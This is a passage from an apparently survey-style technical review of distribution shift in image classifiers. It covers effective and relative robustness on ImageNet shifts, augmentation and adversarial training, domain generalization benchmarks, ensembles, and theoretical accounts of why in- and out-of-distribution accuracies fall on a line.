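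They evaluated 204 ImageNet models in 213 test conditions, for about a billion predictions in total. Besides 78 standard models, the collection includes 86 with a robustness technique and 30 trained on much more data than the usual training set, which a later section covers. In adversarial training, the network learns from pictures that an attack has altered slightly to make it err. Special data augmentation makes less targeted changes, such as adding noise, blur or compression artefacts, repainting a picture in the style of an artwork, or pasting a patch of one picture into another (CutMix). Some models instead have a modified architecture, with small blur filters that make the network's answer depend less on an object's exact position.

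As before, the trend line is fitted only to the standard models. Where a test set had only some of the ImageNet classes, Taori and colleagues restricted the ID test set to the same classes. The fit was almost perfect on ImageNetV2 ($r^2 = 1.00$), good on ObjectNet (0.95) and looser on YTBB-Anchors (0.83).

### Results on ImageNetV2 and ObjectNet

The ResNet-50 variants allow the cleanest comparison because they all modify the same network. The table gives each variant's ImageNet accuracy, average accuracy on synthetically corrupted images, and effective robustness $\rho$ on ImageNetV2.

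| ResNet-50 variant | ImageNet accuracy | Accuracy on corrupted pictures | $\rho$ on ImageNetV2 (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| No technique | 76.1% | 41.6% | −0.77 |
| CutMix | 78.6% | 44.7% | −1.10 |
| Blur filters in the network | 76.8% | 43.3% | −0.12 |
| AugMix | 77.5% | 50.8% | −0.53 |
| DeepAugment | 76.7% | 53.9% | +0.73 |
| DeepAugment and AugMix | 75.8% | 58.3% | −0.08 |
| Training on Gaussian noise | 73.0% | 45.6% | +0.21 |
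| Training on JPEG compression | 73.6% | 41.8% | −0.21 |
| Adversarial training, weaker attack | 62.4% | 32.4% | +0.53 |
| Adversarial training, stronger attack | 47.9% | 23.9% | +1.35 |
| Training on stylized pictures only | 60.2% | 39.4% | +1.40 |

DeepAugment and AugMix, two augmentation methods described below, together raised accuracy on corrupted pictures by almost 17 points but moved the model only 0.7 points relative to the line. A shift that small is hard to interpret because standard models scatter around the line by about a point. Three ordinarily trained ResNet-50s in the testbed have $\rho$ between −0.77 and −0.36, and BN-Inception, an older standard network, has +1.0. The only variants in the table with $\rho$ above +1 lost 16 and 28 points of ImageNet accuracy, and a positive $\rho$ on a weak model is poor evidence of robustness, as the half-random classifier in the worked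 example showed.

Results on ObjectNet were much the same. Some, but not all, of the ResNet-50 variants trained on more data had consistently positive effective and relative robustness across ImageNetV2, ObjectNet and the two sets of single video frames. No other ResNet-50 variants did.

Taori and colleagues do not explain why the techniques fail on these shifts, but their corruption results suggest a reason. Training on one corruption makes a network robust to that corruption but rarely to others. For example, a model trained on pictures with altered colour saturation lost 1 point under that change, while a baseline model lost 12. On neighbouring video frames, however, the two models lost 18 and 19 points respectively. Such training removes a network's sensitivity to a change its designer could specify in advance, and nobody has specified how ImageNetV2 differs from ImageNet.

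### Predicting natural robustness from synthetic robustness

If robustness to artificial corruption predicted robustness to real shifts, researchers could develop techniques on synthetic tests, which are easy to generate. Taori and colleagues checked this by correlating the two kinds of robustness across the non-standard models.

| Natural shift | Correlation with robustness to corruptions | Correlation with robustness to adversarial attacks |
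|---|---|---|
| ImageNetV2 | 0.24 | −0.05 |
| ObjectNet | −0.01 | −0.26 |
| ImageNet-Vid-Robust, single frames | 0.61 | 0.30 |
| YTBB-Robust, single frames | 0.52 | 0.36 |

Some individual corruptions predict better than the average over all of them. For example, effective robustness to added brightness has a correlation of up to 0.56 with effective robustness on ImageNetV2. But such a correlation does not mean that training on the corruption helps. A ResNet-50 trained on brightened images has $\rho = -0.28$ on ImageNetV2, compared with $-0.36$ for one trained without the brightening.

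Failing to correct for ID accuracy can make a synthetic test look much better than it is. Gu and colleagues found correlations near 0.95 between robustness to colour changes and robustness across video frames. Taori and colleagues later found correlations of only 0.1 to 0.5 for similar measures, and they give two possible reasons for the difference. More accurate models do better on both tests, which produces a correlation even if neither kind of robustness affects the other. The two groups also used different video data, and human experts had cleaned the video sets in Taori and colleagues' testbed.

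### Adversarial training on video frames

Adversarial training is the partial exception. Its benefit appears on two test sets of video frames, ImageNet-Vid-Robust (1,109 anchor frames) and YTBB-Robust (2,530), which group each anchor frame with up to 20 neighbouring frames that look nearly the same to a person. ID accuracy here means accuracy on the anchor frames. OOD accuracy is the share of anchor frames for which the model labels the frame and all its neighbours correctly.

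Adversarial training teaches a network to keep the same prediction when an image changes slightly, which is close to what ImageNet-Vid-Robust and YTBB-Robust measure. Among the non-standard models, average accuracy under attack had a correlation of 0.84 with effective robustness on ImageNet-Vid-Robust and 0.70 on YTBB-Robust, far higher than on ImageNetV2.

| Average over adversarially trained models | ImageNet-Vid-Robust | YTBB-Robust |
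|---|---|---|
| $\rho$, all architectures | +6.7 | +4.9 |
| $\rho$, ResNet-50 only | +4.3 | +3.9 |
| $\tau$, ResNet-50 only | −8.5 | −0.7 |

The larger averages, 6.7 and 4.9, cover every adversarially trained model in the testbed. Relative robustness $\tau$ is an average for ResNet-50 alone, so the middle row is the right comparison. On ImageNet-Vid-Robust, the adversarially trained ResNet-50s are 4.3 points above the line but 8.5 points less accurate under the shift than the ordinary network.

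The definitions show where the loss comes from. Let $f$ be the ordinary ResNet-50 and $f'$ the adversarially trained one. If $f$ lies on the line, then

$$\tau(f') = \rho(f') + \beta(\mathrm{acc}_{\text{ID}}(f')) - \beta(\mathrm{acc}_{\text{ID}}(f)).$$

With $\tau = -8.5$ and $\rho = 4.3$, the two $\beta$ terms must differ by −12.8. Adversarial training lowers accuracy on the anchor frames enough that the line predicts a 12.8-point loss on the harder test, and the added stability recovers about a third of it. On YTBB-Robust the predicted loss is 4.6 points and the recovery is 3.9, a net loss of only 0.7 points, and some of the adversarially trained ResNet-50s outperform the ordinary one there. This split between loss and recovery is approximate because it uses averages and the ordinary ResNet-50 may not lie exactly on the line.

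A classifier can also be consistent because it ignores most of the picture. One that answered "dog" every time would lose no accuracy between an anchor frame and its neighbours. The high correlation with attack robustness suggests that adversarial training does more than make the network less sensitive to its input, but the ordinary ResNet-50 is still more accurate on ImageNet-Vid-Robust.

A few augmented ResNet-50s pass both of Taori and colleagues' tests on the anchor frames of YTBB-Robust, with ImageNet pictures as the ID test set. Training on JPEG compression gave $\rho = 5.4$ and $\tau = 6.3$, and training on Gaussian noise gave 3.6 and 4.0. Compression artefacts are common in online video, which might explain the JPEG result, although Taori and colleagues leave the cause open. The gains do not appear on the other natural shifts. YTBB-Robust also has the weakest linear trend of the four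 shifts, probably because its 24 categories match ImageNet's classes poorly.

### Data augmentation on renditions and photographs

Soon after an early draft of the testbed paper appeared, Hendrycks, Dorundo and colleagues (2020) disputed its conclusion that augmentation does not help on natural shifts. Their paper, *The Many Faces of Robustness*, introduced several new test sets and an augmentation method called DeepAugment. DeepAugment takes a network that outputs pictures, such as one for compression or sharpening, randomly damages its weights and internal signals, and passes each training picture through it. The classifier trains on the resulting distorted but recognisable copies along with the originals. AugMix, an older method, applies random combinations of simple operations such as shifting the picture or reducing its number of colours.

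Hendrycks and colleagues' main test set, ImageNet-R, has 30,000 renditions of objects from 200 ImageNet classes, including paintings, embroidery, toys and tattoos. ImageNet's creators told annotators to accept only photos, so the shift is large. The table shows the paper's error rates converted to accuracies. ID accuracy is for the same 200 classes.

| Model | ID accuracy | ImageNet-R accuracy | $\tau$ against ResNet-50 (points) |
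|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 92.1% | 36.1% | – |
| Speckle noise | 91.9% | 37.9% | +1.8 |
| Style transfer | 91.1% | 41.5% | +5.4 |
| AugMix | 92.9% | 41.1% | +5.0 |
| DeepAugment | 92.5% | 42.2% | +6.1 |
| DeepAugment and AugMix | 92.0% | 46.8% | +10.7 |
| Adversarial training | 74.9% | 31.4% | −4.7 |
| ResNet-152, no technique | 93.2% | 41.3% | +5.2 |

AugMix alone gained about as much as the larger ResNet-152 and has nearly the same ID accuracy, so most of its gain could be movement along the line. DeepAugment combined with AugMix has practically the same ID accuracy as the plain ResNet-50, but its accuracy on renditions is 10.7 points higher. Taori and colleagues added ImageNet-R and the DeepAugment models to their own testbed, measured from their own line, and got $\rho = 10.2$ for the ResNet-50 and 11.2 for a larger network. The two teams used different baselines, and both found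 a gain of about ten points, which is many times the scatter of standard models on ImageNetV2.

Adversarial training has the smallest gap between the two accuracies in the table, 43.5 points against 56.0 for the plain network, but also the lowest accuracy on renditions. Among Taori and colleagues' models, an adversarially trained one that also has internal denoising layers does better on renditions, with $\rho = 22.7$ and $\tau = 5.7$ on ImageNet-R, although models of this type score below 70% on ordinary ImageNet. AdvProp, a method that also trains on adversarial pictures, loses much less ID accuracy. An EfficientNet with AdvProp reached 57.8% on ImageNet-R, the highest of any model without extra data, with $\rho = 7.5$. On ImageNetV2, the three smallest EfficientNets trained with AdvProp have $\rho$ of +0.2 (B0), −0.2 (B1) and −0.3 (B2).

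Augmentation helped much less on Hendrycks and colleagues' other test sets. In StreetView StoreFronts, models identify the type of business in a street photograph after training on 2019 pictures from the United States, Mexico and Canada. An ordinary ResNet-50 had an error rate of 27.2% on pictures like the training ones, 28.6% on pictures from an older camera and 56.7% on pictures from France. AugMix lowered the error in France to 55.4% and DeepAugment raised it to 59.1%, but their errors on pictures like the training ones moved in the same directions, to 26.6% and 30.5%.

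In DeepFashion Remixed, a model lists the garments in a photograph, and the shifts change the garments' size, how much of each is hidden, the viewpoint and the zoom. The score is mean average precision, which combines how many garments a model finds with how many of its answers are right. Style transfer raised the ID score from 77.6 to 80.2 and the average OOD score from 55.1 to 57.1. A ResNet-152 trained without any robustness technique scored 80.0 ID and 57.1 OOD. "The Many Faces of Robustness" concludes that only ID performance seems to matter on this dataset.

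They also collected 1,000 blurry photographs from Flickr and found that every intervention that helped on artificial corruptions helped on these too. They take this as support for synthetic tests. But these interventions include using larger networks, so the agreement alone does not distinguish robustness from general accuracy.

The two groups disagree mainly about how to summarize the measurements. ImageNet-R is a natural shift because its pictures are real and unmodified, and augmentation gives large effective robustness on it, so techniques can help on some natural shifts. Taori and colleagues claimed only that techniques offered little or no improvement on the natural shifts then available. Hendrycks and colleagues found no method that helped consistently across shifts. Their explanation is that ordinary networks rely heavily on texture, which renditions change and strong augmentation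 scrambles during training. That would account for the gains on renditions and the lack of gains on French storefronts, where the buildings themselves look different.

### Training objectives built for shift

The ImageNet testbed contains no models with a training objective designed for distribution shift, because Taori and colleagues knew of none for ImageNet. Such objectives usually need training data from several sources, or domains, such as different hospitals. This approach, called domain generalization, tries to use the differences between known domains to prepare a model for an unseen one.

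ERM pools the domains and minimizes the average loss. Group distributionally robust optimization (Group DRO) instead minimizes the loss on whichever domain is currently worst:

$$\min_\theta \max_d L_d(\theta),$$

where $\theta$ stands for the model's parameters and $L_d$ is the average loss on domain $d$. Other methods keep the average loss and add a penalty. CORAL penalizes differences between domains in the means and covariances of the network's internal features. Invariant risk minimization (IRM) penalizes features for which the best final layer differs from one domain to another.

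Papers that introduced such methods often reported gains over ERM, but they used different networks, datasets and ways of choosing hyperparameters. *In Search of Lost Domain Generalization* (Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz, 2020) compared ERM with eight other algorithms under a single protocol called DomainBed, which has seven image datasets with several domains each. For every dataset, the study held out one domain at a time for testing and trained on the rest. Each algorithm got 20 random hyperparameter settings per held-out domain, and the whole study was run three times, for a total of 45,900 trained networks.

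Choosing among the 20 settings is itself a problem, because in real use nobody has labelled data from the unseen domain. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz compared three ways to choose. The accuracies below are averages over the seven datasets.

| How the setting was chosen | ERM | Best rival | Worst rival |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy on held-out data from the training domains | 67.0% | 67.2% (CORAL) | 65.5% (Group DRO) |
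| Accuracy on a training domain left out in turn | 63.8% | 64.7% (MMD) | 61.1% (C-DANN) |
| Accuracy on the test domain itself | 68.9% | 69.4% (MMD) | 68.2% (DANN) |

MMD, DANN and C-DANN all try to make the features of different domains look alike. No other method beat ERM by as much as one point under any model-selection rule, and Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz's tuned ERM also beat the best published results on the four datasets where they made that comparison. They suspect that ERM did well because of the larger network, strong augmentation and careful tuning.

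ERM's average varied by up to 5.1 points depending on how settings were chosen. Much of this variation comes from Colored MNIST, an artificial dataset in which a digit's colour predicts its label differently in each domain. Without it, ERM's averages under the three selection rules are 69.5%, 68.7% and 70.7%. Colored MNIST also has the clearest win for a special objective. IRM reached 70.2% against ERM's 58.5% when settings were chosen using the test domain, but both scored about 52% when settings were chosen using held-out data from the training domains. IRM can therefore find a solution that ignores colour, but ordinary validation data are not enough to identify the settings that produce it.

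DomainBed measures accuracy on unseen domains without fitting trend lines, so it tests relative robustness rather than effective robustness. That is enough for the practical question of whether these objectives improve accuracy on unseen domains, and on average their $\tau$ was close to zero. One could object that an algorithm with an extra penalty to tune needs more than the 20 trials that ERM gets. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz claim only that substantial gains over ERM proved hard to get, not that they are impossible.

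*WILDS* (2020), the benchmark collection that includes the camera-trap, tissue and satellite tasks, makes a similar comparison on ten datasets from real applications, with every method tuned on a validation set that has its own distribution shift. The table gives ERM's OOD score on seven of the datasets (± the standard deviation between training runs) and how many points above or below ERM each special objective scored.

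| Dataset | Score | ERM | CORAL against ERM | IRM against ERM | Group DRO against ERM |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| iWildCam | macro F1 | 31.0 ± 1.3 | +1.8 | −15.9 | −7.1 |
| Camelyon17 | accuracy | 70.3 ± 6.4 | −10.8 | −6.1 | −1.9 |
| RxRx1 (cell pictures from new lab batches) | accuracy | 29.9 ± 0.4 | −1.5 | −21.7 | −6.9 |
| FMoW | worst-region accuracy | 32.3 ± 1.3 | −0.6 | −2.3 | −1.5 |
| Amazon (reviews by new users) | accuracy for the 10th-percentile user | 53.8 ± 0.8 | −0.9 | −1.4 | −0.5 |
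| Py150 (code from new repositories) | accuracy on class and method names | 67.9 ± 0.1 | −2.0 | −3.6 | −2.0 |
| CivilComments | worst-group accuracy | 56.0 ± 3.6 | +9.6 | +10.3 | +14.0 |

Excluding CivilComments, the ten datasets allow 25 comparisons between a special objective and ERM. The special objective did better in one of them, where CORAL beat ERM by 1.8 points on iWildCam. On Camelyon17, runs of a single method vary so much (standard deviations of 6.4 to 8.1 points) that the ranking means little.

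In CivilComments, a model decides whether an online comment is toxic. The comments are grouped by the demographic identities they mention, and the model's score is its accuracy on the group where it does worst. Group DRO raised this score by 14 points, to 70.0%, which is still far below the 92.2% that the ERM model averages over all comments. Part of the reason for the gain is that the shift only changes which examples count. The training data already contain the minority groups, with labels that mark them, so Group DRO can give them more weight. The team attributes the gains of CORAL and IRM on this dataset to its own implementation, which shows the model minority examples more often, rather than to the penalties.

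These comparisons date from 2020, and newer algorithms have since reported better results on DomainBed, but ERM baselines have improved too. *ERM++* (2023) describes a more heavily tuned ERM that beat both the earlier ERM baselines and all recent leading methods on DomainBed. With a vision transformer, it beat plain ERM by 15%. The additions include changes to the amount of training, a warm start and averaging the model's parameters during training. Whether a recipe with parameter averaging still counts as plain ERM partly depends on the definition (a later section covers weight averaging for pretrained models). Either way, better tuning could have produced a good part of the apparent progress from new objectives.

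### Ensembles

An ensemble averages the predicted probabilities of several trained networks. Researchers have long known that ensembles are more accurate than their individual members on shifted data, and a common explanation was that the members make different mistakes, particularly on unfamiliar pictures. If so, an ensemble should lie above the line.

Abe, Buchanan and colleagues (2022), in *Deep Ensembles Work, But Are They Necessary?*, tested this explanation. Averaging does help by an exact amount when one measures error with the Brier score $B$, the squared distance between the predicted probabilities and the correct answer. For members $f_1, \dots, f_M$ with average prediction $\bar{f}$,

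$$\frac{1}{M}\sum_{m=1}^{M} B(f_m) - B(\bar{f}) = \mathrm{Var}(f_1, \dots, f_M).$$

On any test set, ID or OOD, the ensemble's advantage over its average member equals the variance of the members' predictions. An ensemble whose members disagree therefore improves on its average member both ID and OOD, but this may only move it along the line.

Abe and colleagues found that ensembles were more accurate than their members, but their OOD accuracy was what the trend predicts for a single network with the same in-distribution accuracy. They trained ten CIFAR-10 architectures and three ImageNet architectures five times each, from different random starting points, and built each ensemble from four of the five copies. For comparison, they used 137 of the CIFAR-10 networks from the 2021 survey and Taori and colleagues' 78 standard ImageNet models. The lines fitted to the single networks and to the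 ensembles had coefficients within 1% of each other, both for CIFAR-10 against CINIC-10 and for ImageNet against ImageNetV2. The ensembles showed no robustness advantage on loss or Brier score either.

Four copies of one architecture may be too alike, so the team also built ensembles from mixed architectures. They grouped the single models by ID accuracy and drew four at random from each group. These ensembles had no effective robustness. Three methods that imitate an ensemble within one network, using less compute, had none either. One of them was Monte Carlo dropout, which switches off random units at prediction time and averages the results.

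The explanation from disagreement fails because ensemble members disagree more on OOD pictures mostly as a result of each network being less sure about them. When Abe and colleagues compared pictures on which the individual networks were equally unsure, disagreement was nearly the same in the ID and OOD test sets. They also compared an ensemble of four ResNet-18s, picture by picture, with one wider network of about the same accuracy. Both improved on a single ResNet-18 largely on the same pictures, and their improvements had a correlation of 0.81 on CIFAR-10 and 0.76 on CIFAR-10.1.

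The ImageNet results for ensembles of identical networks cover only three architectures, so a small gain could have gone undetected. Abe and colleagues limit their conclusion to large neural networks and expect that ensembles of weaker models might behave differently. But random forests, which are also ensembles, lay on the common line for CIFAR-10 in the 2021 survey. Someone who already has several trained networks can still reliably gain accuracy on both test sets by averaging them.

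More recent work tries to combine models in a way that anticipates the shift. *Robust Satisficing Ensemble* (2026) proposes an objective for label shift, in which class proportions change but the examples within each class stay the same. Its formal guarantee covers changes in the proportions of fixed groups, but the paper also presents results under subpopulation and temporal shifts as evidence of broader robustness. It suggests that making the ensemble less sensitive to which classes it gets wrong may act as a general regularizer. These gains would count as effective robustness only if the ensemble were more accurate under shift than a single model with the same ID accuracy, which is the comparison Abe and colleagues made.

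## Theory: why a line appears and when training should matter

Classical learning theory does not predict a line. Its results on distribution shift limit the gap between a model's two accuracies by a distance between the two distributions:

$$\left|\mathrm{acc}_{\text{ID}}(f) - \mathrm{acc}_{\text{OOD}}(f)\right| \leq d(D, D').$$

$D$ is the source of the ID data and $D'$ the source of the OOD data. One choice for $d$ is the total variation distance, the largest difference between the probabilities that $D$ and $D'$ give to the same event. On a plot of the two accuracies, the bound is a band around the diagonal in which a model can lie anywhere. Models lost 11 to 14 points on ImageNetV2, so a valid distance is at least 0.14, and for a model with 76% ID accuracy the bound allows any OOD accuracy from 62% to 90%. Real models with that ID accuracy score close to 64%. Miller and colleagues point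 out that a bound of this kind can make OOD accuracy predictable only by forcing it to equal ID accuracy, but the trends they measured are very tight and well below the diagonal.

### A Gaussian model that produces a line

Miller and colleagues therefore built a small mathematical model in which a line does appear. There are two classes, $y = 1$ and $y = -1$, equally common. An example $x$ is a list of $d$ numbers drawn from a bell curve centred on $\mu$ for one class and on $-\mu$ for the other, with the same variance $\sigma^2$ in every direction:

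$$x \mid y \sim \mathcal{N}(\mu \cdot y,\ \sigma^2 I).$$

A linear classifier has a list of weights $\theta$ and answers with the sign of $\theta^\top x$. It is right when $y \cdot \theta^\top x$ is positive. This quantity follows a bell curve with mean $\theta^\top\mu$ and standard deviation $\sigma\|\theta\|$, so

$$\mathrm{acc}_{\text{ID}}(\theta) = \Phi\left(\frac{\theta^\top \mu}{\sigma\|\theta\|}\right), \qquad \Phi^{-1}(\mathrm{acc}_{\text{ID}}(\theta)) = \frac{\theta^\top \mu}{\sigma\|\theta\|}.$$

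In this model, the probit of a classifier's accuracy is its signal-to-noise ratio, which is its average score for the right answer divided by that score's standard deviation. The probit scale is therefore the natural one for comparing accuracies here.

The shift changes the mean and the spread:

$$\mu' = \alpha\mu + \beta\Delta, \qquad \sigma' = \gamma\sigma.$$

The numbers $\alpha$, $\beta$ and $\gamma$ are positive constants ($\beta$ has nothing to do with the baseline function $\beta(x)$), and $\Delta$ is a random direction of length 1. Putting the new mean and spread into the accuracy formula gives

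$$\Phi^{-1}(\mathrm{acc}_{\text{OOD}}(\theta)) = \frac{\alpha}{\gamma}\,\Phi^{-1}(\mathrm{acc}_{\text{ID}}(\theta)) + \frac{\beta}{\gamma\sigma}\cdot\frac{\theta^\top\Delta}{\|\theta\|}.$$

The first term is a line with slope $\alpha/\gamma$. The other term depends on how far the classifier's weights happen to point along $\Delta$. Training uses only ID data, which carry no information about $\Delta$, and two unrelated directions in a space with many dimensions are almost perpendicular. Their overlap is typically about $1/\sqrt{d}$. The theorem makes this precise. With probability at least $1-\delta$,

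$$\left|\Phi^{-1}(\mathrm{acc}_{\text{OOD}}(\theta)) - \frac{\alpha}{\gamma}\Phi^{-1}(\mathrm{acc}_{\text{ID}}(\theta))\right| \leq \frac{\beta}{\gamma\sigma}\sqrt{\frac{2\log(2/\delta)}{d}}.$$

For example, with the values from the paper's simulation ($d = 100{,}000$, $\alpha = 0.7$, $\beta = 0.5$, $\gamma = 1$) and $\sigma = 1$, a classifier with 90% ID accuracy has a predicted OOD accuracy of 81.5%, because its probit of 1.282 is multiplied by 0.7 to give 0.897. With 95% probability, the random overlap moves the probit by at most 0.0043, or about 0.1 percentage points of accuracy. In 100 dimensions, the limit would be about 3.6 points in either direction. The guarantee covers $N$ classifiers at once if $2N/\delta$ replaces $2/\delta$, so even 3,000 classifiers would probably all lie within 0.3 points of the line.

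In this model, training choices cannot reliably produce effective robustness. Changing the learning rate, penalty, optimizer or stopping point changes $\theta$, and hence the signal-to-noise ratio, but none of these choices depends on $\Delta$, so none can be expected to turn the weights towards it.

In the simulation, Miller and colleagues trained logistic and ridge regression on 30 to 100 examples, and the classifiers fell on the predicted line. Nearest neighbours and random forests did too, although they are not linear and the theorem does not cover them.

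### Shifts that break the line

The theorem assumes that the shift direction is independent of the classifier. Suppose an adversary sees the classifier and picks $\Delta$ to point directly against its weights. The overlap is then $-1$ instead of roughly 0.003, and OOD accuracy in the example falls from 81.5% to 65.4%. In the simulation, Miller and colleagues chose a shift vector of length 0.03 to target one linear classifier. This broke the trend, most of all for the targeted classifier.

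Independence can also fail in a way that helps OOD accuracy, because pretraining data from a broader source may carry information about $\Delta$. To imitate this, the team added 50 or 100 training examples from a third distribution whose mean was close to that of the shifted distribution. This raised OOD accuracy and lowered ID accuracy. For each amount of extra data, the models lay roughly on a separate line, much as pretrained networks do on iWildCam, although the theorem does not guarantee a line in this case.

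A third assumption is that the data vary equally in every direction. Let the variation have a general covariance matrix $\Sigma$, and let the shift add noise of variance $s^2$ to every feature. The two probits are then

$$\Phi^{-1}(\mathrm{acc}_{\text{ID}}) = \frac{\theta^\top\mu}{\sqrt{\theta^\top\Sigma\theta}}, \qquad \Phi^{-1}(\mathrm{acc}_{\text{OOD}}) = \frac{\theta^\top\mu}{\sqrt{\theta^\top\Sigma\theta + s^2\|\theta\|^2}}.$$

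The square of their ratio is $1 + s^2\|\theta\|^2/(\theta^\top\Sigma\theta)$. All classifiers fall on one line only if this number is the same for every $\theta$, which requires $\Sigma$ to be a multiple of the identity. If the added noise instead has a covariance proportional to $\Sigma$, all classifiers again fall on one line.

An invented example with two features that vary independently illustrates the effect. The large feature has a mean of 1 and a variance of 1, and the small feature has a mean of 0.1 and a variance of 0.01, so each has a signal-to-noise ratio of 1. The shift adds noise of variance 0.1 to both.

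| Weight on large feature | Weight on small feature | ID accuracy | OOD accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 84.1% | 83.0% |
| 0 | 1 | 84.1% | 61.8% |
| 1 | 10 | 92.1% | 71.7% |
| 1 | 1 | 86.3% | 84.1% |

The two single-feature classifiers have the same ID accuracy, but their OOD accuracies differ by 21 points because the noise hardly affects the large feature and swamps the small one. Weights in the ratio 1 to 10 are the best possible for ID data, but under the shift they are more than 12 points less accurate than equal weights.

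Ordinary training choices decide which of these classifiers one gets. The small feature needs ten times the weight of the large one to produce the same average score, which makes its ridge penalty (the squared weight added to the loss) 100 times as large. With plenty of data and no penalty, least-squares regression gives the small feature ten times the weight of the large one. With a penalty coefficient of 0.1, it gives them equal weights, which are the best possible under this shift.

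The optimizer also matters. Starting from zero, the first step of plain gradient descent on the logistic loss gives weights in the ratio 10 to 1, because the gradient for the small feature is ten times smaller. Adam scales each parameter's step by its recent gradient sizes, so its first step gives equal weights. With enough training both reach the ratio 1 to 10, so which optimizer does better under noise can depend on when training stops.

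Miller and colleagues simulated this case with 500 features, some with a variance close to zero, and the linear trend disappeared. The logistic and ridge regressions with the strongest ridge penalties did best under shift. Logistic regression with an $\ell_1$ penalty, which penalizes the sum of the weights' absolute values and tends to set many weights to zero, did not do well.

### The test with matched noise

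In photographs, neighbouring pixels tend to have similar values, so coarse patterns account for most of the variation and fine ones for little. Under the covariance argument, independent noise on every pixel should therefore break the trend, while noise with the same covariance as the photographs should leave it mostly intact.

Miller and colleagues added each kind of noise separately to the CIFAR-10 test set, at similar strength, and evaluated the same models on both versions. The linear fit had an $R^2$ of 0.44 with independent noise and 0.93 with matched noise.

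The result is good evidence that the shape of the noise matters, since the models and the original pictures were the same in both cases. It does not show that the Gaussian model explains the lines on natural shifts such as ImageNetV2, which was not built by adding noise to ImageNet. The covariance argument also does not obviously explain why corruptions produce straighter trends on ImageNet than on CIFAR-10. Miller and colleagues say that a full theory would explain why fog and rebuilt test sets give a line when simple noise does not, and their theory does not explain this.

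### Models that make similar mistakes

The Gaussian theorem also fails to reproduce the offset of the real lines. Its line has no offset, so a model with 50% ID accuracy should have 50% OOD accuracy, but Baek and colleagues fitted an offset of −0.216 for CIFAR-10.1. The formula above would produce an offset if every classifier had the same overlap with $\Delta$, instead of an overlap near zero. All the models would then lose the same extra amount on the probit scale and still form a line. On this reading, a line requires the shift to affect the models alike.

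Mania and Sra (2020), in *Why do classifier accuracies show linear trends under distribution shift?*, start from this kind of similarity, without assuming bell curves or linear classifiers. Earlier work by Mania and others had found that two image classifiers are both right or both wrong on the same picture much more often than they would be if their mistakes were independent. On ImageNet, the probability was about 0.25 higher.

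Suppose three models have ID accuracies of 60%, 70% and 80%, and each gets right everything that the weaker ones get right. All three are right on 60% of the images, only the better two on another 10%, and only the best on a further 10%. The three models stay on a line exactly when the shift changes the size of both 10% groups by the same factor. In an extreme example from the paper, the group that only the better two get right grows to 40% and the group that only the best gets right disappears, so the OOD accuracies are 50%, 90% and 90%.

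A line therefore requires two conditions. One limits the dominance probability, the chance that the weaker of two models is right on a picture and the stronger is wrong:

$$P(f_i \text{ right and } f_j \text{ wrong}) \leq \zeta \quad \text{whenever } \mathrm{acc}_{\text{ID}}(f_i) \leq \mathrm{acc}_{\text{ID}}(f_j).$$

The other requires that the shift does not change the relevant groups too much. For any three models, take a group $A$ of pictures defined by which of the models are right, leaving out the pictures that all or none get right. If $P$ and $Q$ are the ID and OOD probabilities, then

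$$(1-\delta_1)P(A) - \nu_1 \leq Q(A) \leq (1+\delta_2)P(A) + \nu_2.$$

When $\zeta = 0$ and the three ID accuracies are $a_1 < a_2 < a_3$, the middle model's distance $r$ from the line through the other two satisfies

$$r \leq (\delta_1+\delta_2)\frac{(a_3-a_2)(a_2-a_1)}{a_3-a_1} + \max\{\nu_1,\nu_2\} + \left(1+\frac{\max\{a_3-a_2,\ a_2-a_1\}}{a_3-a_1}\right)\nu_2.$$

Mania and Sra estimated these quantities for 66 ImageNet models. Every dominance probability was below 0.09, and 76% were below 0.05. For the shift to ImageNetV2, they covered all 274,560 group probabilities by letting a group shrink by up to 31% ($\delta_1$) or grow by up to 38% ($\delta_2$), with an extra margin of 0.5 percentage points below ($\nu_1$) and 0.8 above ($\nu_2$). With these values and accuracies of 60%, 70% and 80%, perfectly ordered models can be at most 5.5 points off the line, while models that make independent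 mistakes can be 16.3 points off. A numerical search that allowed dominance probabilities of up to 0.05 gave a maximum of 8.4 points, or 4.2 after moving the line to split the error evenly.

The largest observed deviation from a straight line on percentage axes was 4.4 points, so the guarantee is about the right size, but it is too loose to rule out an effect of one or two points from a training choice. On the probit scale the largest deviation was only 1.0 point. The limits in the theory follow the probit curve closely, so Mania and Sra suspect that the good probit fit may be partly luck. A two-piece straight line fitted the same models almost as well ($R^2$ of 0.997, against 0.998 for the probit). For CIFAR-10.1 the guarantee is weak, because rare groups of pictures became much more common, which requires $\delta_2 = 1.7$.

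According to the theory, a training choice can lift a model above the line only if it changes which pictures the model gets right, not just how many. The ensembles that Abe and colleagues tested did not meet this requirement, since they improved largely on the same pictures as a single wider network. Mania and Sra guess that CLIP, a model trained on 400 million captioned web pictures, differs from earlier models in this way, but they did not test it. They also leave open whether models are so similar because of the training data, the model classes or something else.

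### Exact results for very large linear models

Another line of theory sets aside real images and studies models simple enough to solve exactly in the limit of infinitely many features and examples. In *Covariate Shift in High-Dimensional Random Feature Regression*, Tripuraneni, Adlam and Pennington (2021) studied a network with one hidden layer whose weights are random and fixed, so training fits only the output layer. The inputs are Gaussian, and the target is a linear function of the input plus noise. The shift changes the covariance of the inputs but not the rule that links input to target, which makes it a covariate shift.

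They proved that OOD squared error is an exact linear function of ID squared error as the network's width varies, provided that the network has more hidden units than training examples (the overparameterized regime) and is trained without a ridge penalty. With a penalty, the relation is only approximately linear, and with fewer hidden units than examples, it clearly fails.

The slope depends on the shift. For a hard shift, roughly one that moves variation into directions that varied little in training, the slope is at least 1, so an improvement on ID data brings at least as large an improvement on OOD data. For an easy shift, it is at most 1. Tripuraneni and colleagues compared this prediction with results from ImageNet models and found a slope above 1 for greyscale pictures and below 1 for a rebuilt test set containing only pictures on which human annotators strongly agreed.

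Their results also show when tuning should matter. In a network with fewer hidden units than examples, the best ridge penalty for a hard shift is much larger than the best one for ID data, so tuning on ID data hurts OOD performance. As the width grows without limit, the two penalties become equal, provided the shift leaves the overall scale of the inputs unchanged. This suggests that the usual practice of tuning on ID data loses little OOD performance in very wide models, at least for shifts of this kind.

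Wider models also lose less performance under shift, but width does not help with every kind of shift. *Minimum-Norm Interpolation Under Covariate Shift* (2024) analyses linear models that fit the training data exactly with the smallest possible weights. Extra parameters made these models more robust to shifts in the many directions with little variance, but did not affect robustness to shifts in the few directions that carry the signal.

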